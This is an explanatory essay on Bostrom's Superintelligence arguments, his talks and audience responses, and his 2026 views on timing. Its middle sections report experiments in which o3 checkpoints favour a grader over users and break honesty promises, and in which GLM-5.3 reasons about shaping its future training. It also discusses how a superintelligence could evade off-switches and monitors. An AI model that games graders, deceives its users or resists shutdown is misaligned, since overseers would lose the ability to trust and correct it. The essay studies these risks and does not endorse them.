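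Vincent Müller, who ran the expert survey with Bostrom, later argued with Michael Cannon in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* (2021) that the case for existential risk uses "intelligence" in two senses, so its premises may not fit together. To take control from humanity, a machine would need general intelligence, which in people includes the ability to reflect on their goals. Müller and Cannon find the orthogonality thesis plausible only for instrumental intelligence, the skill of pursuing goals that are already fixed. A machine with general intelligence might consider whether proving a theorem justified using up a planet, and decide against it.

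A defender can reply that a machine could be powerful without ever questioning its goals, since it could still write software, persuade people and design weapons. If it did reflect, it would judge any new goal by its present ones, and goal-content integrity would usually give it a reason to refuse the change. This reply supports the claim that catastrophe is possible, but not that it is the default outcome, because people do sometimes revise their deepest goals, and nobody knows whether machines that learned from people would do the same.

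### Limiting a machine and shaping its goals

In the book, Bostrom divides possible solutions to the control problem into capability control, which limits what a system can do, and motivation selection, which shapes its goals.

Capability control means isolating a system, restricting its computing power or information, or installing monitors that halt it at signs of trouble. Bostrom thought these measures were useful during development, but only temporarily. They depend on the designers having foreseen every weakness, and a much more intelligent system might find one they had missed. They also make a system less useful, because a machine that can't affect the outside world can't cure a disease. Its owners would be tempted to loosen the restrictions, and a less careful competitor might never impose them.

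In his TED talk (transcript on Amara), Bostrom compared a superintelligence to a genie that people shouldn't expect to keep in its bottle forever. He argued that it would have to share human values to be safe even after it got out.

Motivation selection can take several forms. Programmers could write rules or values for the machine to follow. They could give it modest aims, such as answering questions. They could start with a mind whose motives were already acceptable, perhaps an emulation of a decent person, and make it more intelligent. Or they could have the machine work out what it should value.

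### Value loading and indirect normativity

Whichever values people choose, they still have to get the machine to adopt them as its final goals, a problem Bostrom calls value loading. The obvious method is to write the values down, and the book gives a series of examples of this going wrong. A machine told to make people smile paralyses their faces into permanent grins. If its programmers forbid it to interfere with facial muscles, it stimulates the part of the brain that controls them. If they tell it to make people happy instead, it puts electrodes in the brain's pleasure centres.

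Each correction rules out one bad solution and leaves many others, because ordinary words such as "happy" depend on a huge amount of shared understanding that nobody has written out. A programmer would have to turn all of it into code. Bostrom thought a superintelligence might fully understand that its makers had meant something else, but it would still have the goal they had written.

Timing is also a problem. A system can't have human happiness as its goal until it is intelligent enough to understand happiness, and by then it may already have other goals and a reason to protect them.

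Giving a machine even a complete list of present-day values might be a mistake. Many people a few centuries ago would have included slavery, and people today may be wrong about something just as serious. Bostrom therefore favoured *indirect normativity*, in which people specify how to find the right values and the machine does most of the work of finding them. His main example was Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition. Roughly, the machine would do what humanity would want if people knew more and had thought longer, insofar as their wishes agreed.

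To explain how a machine could learn its values, Bostrom imagines a description of them in a sealed envelope. The machine's final goal is to carry out whatever is described there. It can't read the description, so it has to study the world, and people in particular, to work out the probable contents. As it learns more, its beliefs about the contents change but its final goal doesn't. Goal-content integrity would then benefit people, because the machine would try to protect its goal of finding out what they value and acting on it.

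The difficulty is deciding what goes into the envelope. Someone has to settle whose values count, how to correct for ignorance, and what to do when people disagree. An error at that stage could be as permanent as an error in a list.

Developers of current systems train a model to predict human text, then reward it for answers that people or automatic graders judge to be good. They use neither a list nor an envelope. Models trained this way have learned that nobody who asks for a smile wants a paralysed face. This fits fairly well with Goertzel's suggestion that an AI might absorb human values from dealing with people, without an explicit formula. But learning what people value is different from having it as a goal. One model can earn its rewards by trying to do what people want, and another by trying to do whatever the grader rewards. The two behave the same way as long as the grader rewards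 what people want.

### Experiments on the goals of current models

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to tell these two kinds of model apart. The researchers, from the safety organization Apollo Research and from OpenAI, gave models false beliefs that set the grader against users or developers. They trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents. For one copy, the documents described a grader that preferred one coding style and users who preferred the opposite. For the other copy, they swapped the preferences. The styles were matters of taste, such as single or double quotation marks. Both copies then wrote code, and the researchers compared them:

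Gap = R(grader prefers the style, users don't) − R(users prefer the style, grader doesn't)

*R* is the share of answers that use the style. A positive gap means the model sides with the grader. For most comparisons, the researchers used log-odds instead of percentages so they could compare styles that models use almost always or almost never with more evenly balanced ones. To check the method, they tested it on models they had trained to please a known party. On short programming tasks, it identified the right party every time.

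They then tested versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a training run without safety training. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, the models sided with the grader more as training went on. In another test, a model had to choose between keeping an explicit promise of honesty and breaking it to complete a task. The table shows how often each version broke the promise.

| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards completing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
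|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Later | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

This is good evidence for Bostrom's worry about value loading. Developers can reward the behaviour they want and still produce a model guided by something else, and in this run the problem grew with training. The result is also an example of the kind of mismatch that the orthogonality thesis allows, though it can't establish a claim about every level of intelligence and nearly every goal. It is even weaker evidence for instrumental convergence, because the test doesn't distinguish a model whose final goal is the grader's approval from one that seeks approval as a means to another goal. The o3 results come from coding tasks and from models without the safety training that a released product would receive. Højmark and colleagues also couldn't rule out that some unnoticed feature of the invented documents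 favoured one side.

Researchers are becoming able to measure which goals are likely, which was Goertzel's question. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a mathematical framework for identifying which pressures in reinforcement learning, or training by reward, make a given trait more common.

Another finding bears on goal-content integrity. *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* (Højmark and Newman, 2026) reports observations from records of a Chinese language model's reasoning during standard tests. GLM-5.3 occasionally considered, unprompted, how its actions might shape future models through training. In some cases it reasoned that a bad action now could make similar actions more likely later, and took this into account when deciding what to do.

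Bostrom predicted that intelligent agents would have a reason to think about changes to their goals, and GLM-5.3 did so in tests that mentioned neither training nor future models. But the finding comes from selected examples, and it doesn't show that the model has stable final goals or would resist a change to them. The model seemed to be protecting goals it believed its developers wanted, but Højmark and Newman warn that the same reasoning could preserve bad goals. Their best guess is that this reasoning developed out of reward-seeking during training. The model may also have been imitating its training text, which probably includes some of what people have written about this possibility over the years.

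## The audience's questions and the talk's reach

### Kurzweil and Bostrom

Nobody appears to have published a transcript or a detailed account of the discussion that Kurzweil opened at Google, so readers can only check what he asked and how well Bostrom answered by using the recording. But both men explained their views elsewhere, and they disagreed.

Kurzweil expected people to merge with their machines. *The Doomsday Invention*, the New Yorker's profile of Bostrom (Khatchadourian, 2015), describes Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) as a best-seller that prophesied this merger for the foreseeable future. He later said on the Lex Fridman Podcast (*Ray Kurzweil*) that by 2045 people would be able to multiply their intelligence "many millions fold". In an essay for *Time* three months after the Google talk, he accepted that AI could be dangerous but argued that people had a duty to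 pursue its benefits while controlling the danger. Biologists had managed something similar in 1975, when they agreed on safety guidelines for genetic engineering at Asilomar in California. He was also reassured that a billion or more people already used AI, so no single group controlled it.

Bostrom wanted the benefits too, but he expected a different order of events. Kurzweil predicted that people would become more intelligent along with their machines, in which case people with unimproved brains would never have to face a superintelligence. Bostrom thought brain implants were an unlikely route to superintelligence, and Khatchadourian reports that Bostrom suggested superintelligent AI would hasten the uploading of human minds. If so, people would merge with machines too late to help control the first superintelligence. Wide access to AI would also protect people less if a fast takeoff let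 one project pull far ahead of the rest. The biologists at Asilomar were writing rules for organisms that, unlike a superintelligence, couldn't plan a way around them.

### Questions on Reddit

Bostrom also took questions from the public on Reddit. A citation on Pablo Stafforini's website dates the session to 24 September 2014, two days after Google posted the video. The questioners raised common doubts.

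One reader compared Bostrom to a bear writing about superbears. The bear would imagine bigger claws but never a human being, and the reader asked why people should do any better at imagining a superintelligence. In *Science AMA Series*, Bostrom agreed that current ideas on the subject were probably very naive. He said people should avoid being overconfident or locking their misconceptions into the machine, so that it would leave room for "moral growth".

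This is a good argument for indirect normativity, but it concedes the objection, and Bostrom could have defended himself better. The same reader imagined a chimpanzee philosopher who expects superchimps to own enormous sticks for fishing out ants. That chimpanzee would be wrong about what humans want, but it would have been right to predict that superchimps would take over much of the forest. The instrumental convergence thesis makes predictions of this second kind.

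Another reader asked about John Searle, a philosopher who had just attacked the book in *The New York Review of Books*. Searle was famous for the "Chinese room", in which someone who knows no Chinese answers questions in Chinese by following rules for arranging symbols. He concluded that running a program isn't enough for understanding. Bostrom thought other philosophers had refuted this many times. He added that even if superintelligent computers weren't "really" intelligent, they could still be dangerous, and "dead really is dead". This reply works for the question of danger, since a chess program beats people whether or not it understands chess. Bostrom also complained that Searle took him to believe superintelligence was imminent, though he was fairly agnostic about the date.

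The head of a student futurist society, who had attended the Harvard talk, asked for reasons to doubt that existential risk deserves so much time and money. Bostrom offered several. Research on such risks might spread dangerous knowledge. Ethical theories that add up everyone's welfare might be false, and preventing extinction might matter much less under some other theory. From a selfish point of view, the risk might be too low or too hard to influence to justify spending money on it. He didn't say how much weight he gave to any of these reasons.

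Bostrom expected machines to eventually do almost every job more cheaply than people. People would then have to live on income from capital and on transfers, in a culture that didn't look down on idleness. One reader objected that many people are unhappy without productive work, whatever others think of them. Bostrom returned to this problem in his 2024 book *Deep Utopia*, about what people would do once technology had solved their practical problems.

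When asked whether the rewards of AI outweighed the risks, Bostrom said it depended on the alternative. But he said he would count it as "bad news" if someone discovered that superintelligence was physically impossible.

Bostrom faced a different doubt in 2015, when he spoke at the Royal Society in London to a more technical audience that included researchers from Google. According to Khatchadourian, one attendee said people couldn't even control computer worms, so they had no hope of containing an advanced AI. Bostrom answered that he was frustrated both by people who thought the problem was hopeless and by people who thought it would solve itself. He said both views gave people an excuse to do nothing. He was right about that, but he gave the attendee no reason to think the problem could be solved.

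### Switching a machine off

The Oxford Martin School published an interview, *Nick Bostrom on artificial intelligence* (Bostrom, 2014), on the same day as the Reddit session. Bostrom was asked whether people could simply pull the plug. He began with systems that have no plans, and asked where anyone would find the off-switch for the Internet. He said a "free-roaming" superintelligent agent would be harder to stop, because it could foresee the attempt and take precautions. It would have a motive to preserve itself, since a machine whose goal is to make paperclips would make fewer of them if it were switched off. He also asked whether the other great apes would stand a much better chance against us if every human had an off-switch on the back of the neck.

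The Internet comparison is weak. The Internet is hard to switch off because many organizations own parts of it, whereas a company can shut down a system that runs only in its own data centre. The ape comparison is better, but it applies only if the machine is already more intelligent than people, and "free-roaming" implies that it has already got out. Until then the off switch should work, although a treacherous turn could keep people from noticing in time that they needed it. Bostrom's answer shows why nobody should rely on the switch as a last resort, but it isn't a reason to go without one during development.

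In January 2015 an NPR interviewer asked him how machines could undo people who can turn them on and off. He replied that he saw no danger "right now" (WVPE, 2015).

He gave much the same answer about the off-switch in his TED talk that spring, and added that people might have come to depend on the machine. IBTimes UK's *AI expert Nick Bostrom* reported this as a prediction that the first AI to surpass human intelligence will be impossible to switch off, but the words it quotes from him, "not necessarily so easy", are milder. One viewer thought Bostrom should also have mentioned careless or malicious developers, a problem that remains even if no machine ever outwits the people controlling it.

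### The reach of the talk

There is little evidence of how widely the Google talk spread. Integral Options reposted the video two days after it appeared and called it "an excellent talk", but the post received no comments. The listener who found Bostrom's talks very similar linked to the recording that November, mainly for the questions. A discussion on the community site MetaFilter, *Artificial Intelligence as an existential threat* (2014), began on 16 September, before Google published the video. It linked to an excerpt from the book and a review, so it shows interest in the book rather than the talk.

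Bostrom's TED talk, *What happens when our computers get smarter than we are?*, went up on YouTube on 27 April 2015. A page summarizing it showed 2.7 million views in June 2026, though that count may have been out of date and excludes people who watched on TED's own site. The Google video has no comparable dated figure. The TED talk was probably more important for a general audience. It compressed the argument into about a quarter of an hour and kept the most memorable examples, including the machine told to make people smile. The Google recording includes more of the reasoning and shows a technical audience questioning it.

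The famous endorsements were all for the book. Elon Musk recommended it on Twitter in August 2014, a month before the Google talk, and warned that AI was "potentially more dangerous than nukes". Bill Gates recommended it in 2015 and, according to Khatchadourian, asked in a talk in China how anyone could fail to see "what a huge challenge this is". Sam Altman also praised it in 2015, the year he co-founded OpenAI in December. Bostrom's website quotes him calling it "the best thing I've seen on this topic".

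In November 2015, Khatchadourian wrote that Bostrom had "acquired the status of a sage" among Silicon Valley's elite. Musk had pledged $10 million for research on AI safety, and Bostrom's institute was about to receive $1.5 million from him. Khatchadourian mentions Google's headquarters only as one stop on the lecture circuit and doesn't credit the talk there with changing anyone's mind. He suggests that the book drew a strong response partly because AI had recently made striking progress.

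Many AI researchers were unimpressed. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, spoke of a "Frankenstein complex", and the Microsoft researcher Jaron Lanier compared the worry to religion. Stuart Russell, co-author of the field's standard textbook, sided with Bostrom and said that, as far as he knew, nobody had proved the problems weren't real.

Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks then at Google, agreed with part of the argument. At the Royal Society he told Bostrom that he expected AI no sooner than 2070 and that political systems would use it to terrorize people. When Bostrom asked why he did the research, Hinton said "the prospect of discovery is too sweet". He also told Khatchadourian that less intelligent things have a poor record of controlling more intelligent ones. Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the dangers, but he attributed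 his greater alarm to the progress of language models.

People in the industry still recognize the influence of Bostrom's work as a whole. In his newsletter *Import AI 445*, Anthropic co-founder Clark (2026) describes him as an academic who introduced many people to superintelligence and AI risk. No known source traces a particular decision, at Google or elsewhere, to the September 2014 talk.

### Bostrom's views in 2026

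In 2014 Bostrom said nobody knew when superintelligence would arrive. By August 2026 he was describing it on his website as "presumably not very far off". He writes there that people mostly spent the years since the book "on the couch munching potato chips" when they could have been preparing.

Bostrom's working paper *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) looks like a bigger change. He argues that people alive today may be better off with a very risky superintelligence than with none. He rejects the comparison with Russian roulette and prefers heart surgery, where the patient may die on the operating table but will die of the disease without the operation. About 170,000 people die every day, and a superintelligence might cure most of what kills them.

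His simplest model assumes that the average person has 40 years left to live. If superintelligence goes well, everyone's death rate falls to that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. Let *x* be the probability that launching it kills everyone at once. Launching then increases life expectancy if

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This is true for any risk below about 97 percent, but that limit depends heavily on the 1,400-year figure. If a successful superintelligence raised remaining life expectancy to only 60 years, the limit would be 33 percent.

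People could also wait while researchers made the launch safer. In Bostrom's next model the risk falls by a fixed fraction each year, but people go on dying at the usual rate. The best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to

(m₀ − m₁) ÷ (m₀ + r)

Here m₀ is the present death rate (1/40 a year), m₁ is the rate after a successful launch (1/1,400), and *r* is the continuous rate at which safety work reduces the risk. The table shows the formula's results for an initial risk of 50 percent.

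| Fall in risk each year | Best delay | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | 50% |
| 10% | 9.4 years | 19% |
| 50% | 3.9 years | 3% |
| 90% | 1.7 years | 1% |

Very slow progress isn't worth waiting for, and very fast progress soon makes further waiting unnecessary. The longest delays come in between.

The best delay in Bostrom's model is longer if people dislike gambling with their lives, and shorter if life after superintelligence would be much better. Old and sick people gain most from an early launch, while young people have more time to wait. He also expects safety research to go fastest once researchers have the finished system to test. In many versions of the model, it is therefore best to build the system quickly and then pause for months or a few years before launching it, a strategy he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He warns that a badly run pause could push the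 work into military programs or become a permanent ban.

In *Full speed ahead*, the Swedish mathematical statistician Olle Haggstrom calls Bostrom's paper accelerationist and finds that position "abhorrent". He had praised the 2014 book as perhaps the most important alarm bell since *Silent Spring*. His label is partly fair, since in many of Bostrom's scenarios the best policy is to launch sooner than developers otherwise would.

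But the calculation counts only people who are already alive. The book ends by making the reduction of existential risk the main moral priority from an "impersonal" perspective, which also counts everyone who might live in the future. From that perspective, even a very long delay could be worthwhile if it made extinction less likely, as Bostrom had argued in 2003. In his preface to the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he says he planned to analyse this perspective too but set it aside because of length. He told a reader of the paper that he wouldn't argue that counting only existing people is correct, or that it is the view he would endorse all things considered.

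The paper therefore doesn't retract the book's argument. Bostrom's enthusiasm for superintelligence isn't new either. In 2015 he told the Royal Society it would be "tragic" if people never developed machine intelligence to its full capacity. In Levy's WIRED interview, *Nick Bostrom Has a Plan for Humanity’s ‘Big Retirement’*, he calls himself a "fretful optimist".

His position on stopping AI development has shifted more clearly. In 2014 he called the question of whether to stop "somewhat idle", because there was no prospect of anyone doing so. By 2026 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, also of MIRI, were campaigning for a global ban, and Bostrom had begun to argue that the people a ban was meant to protect could lose a great deal from it.
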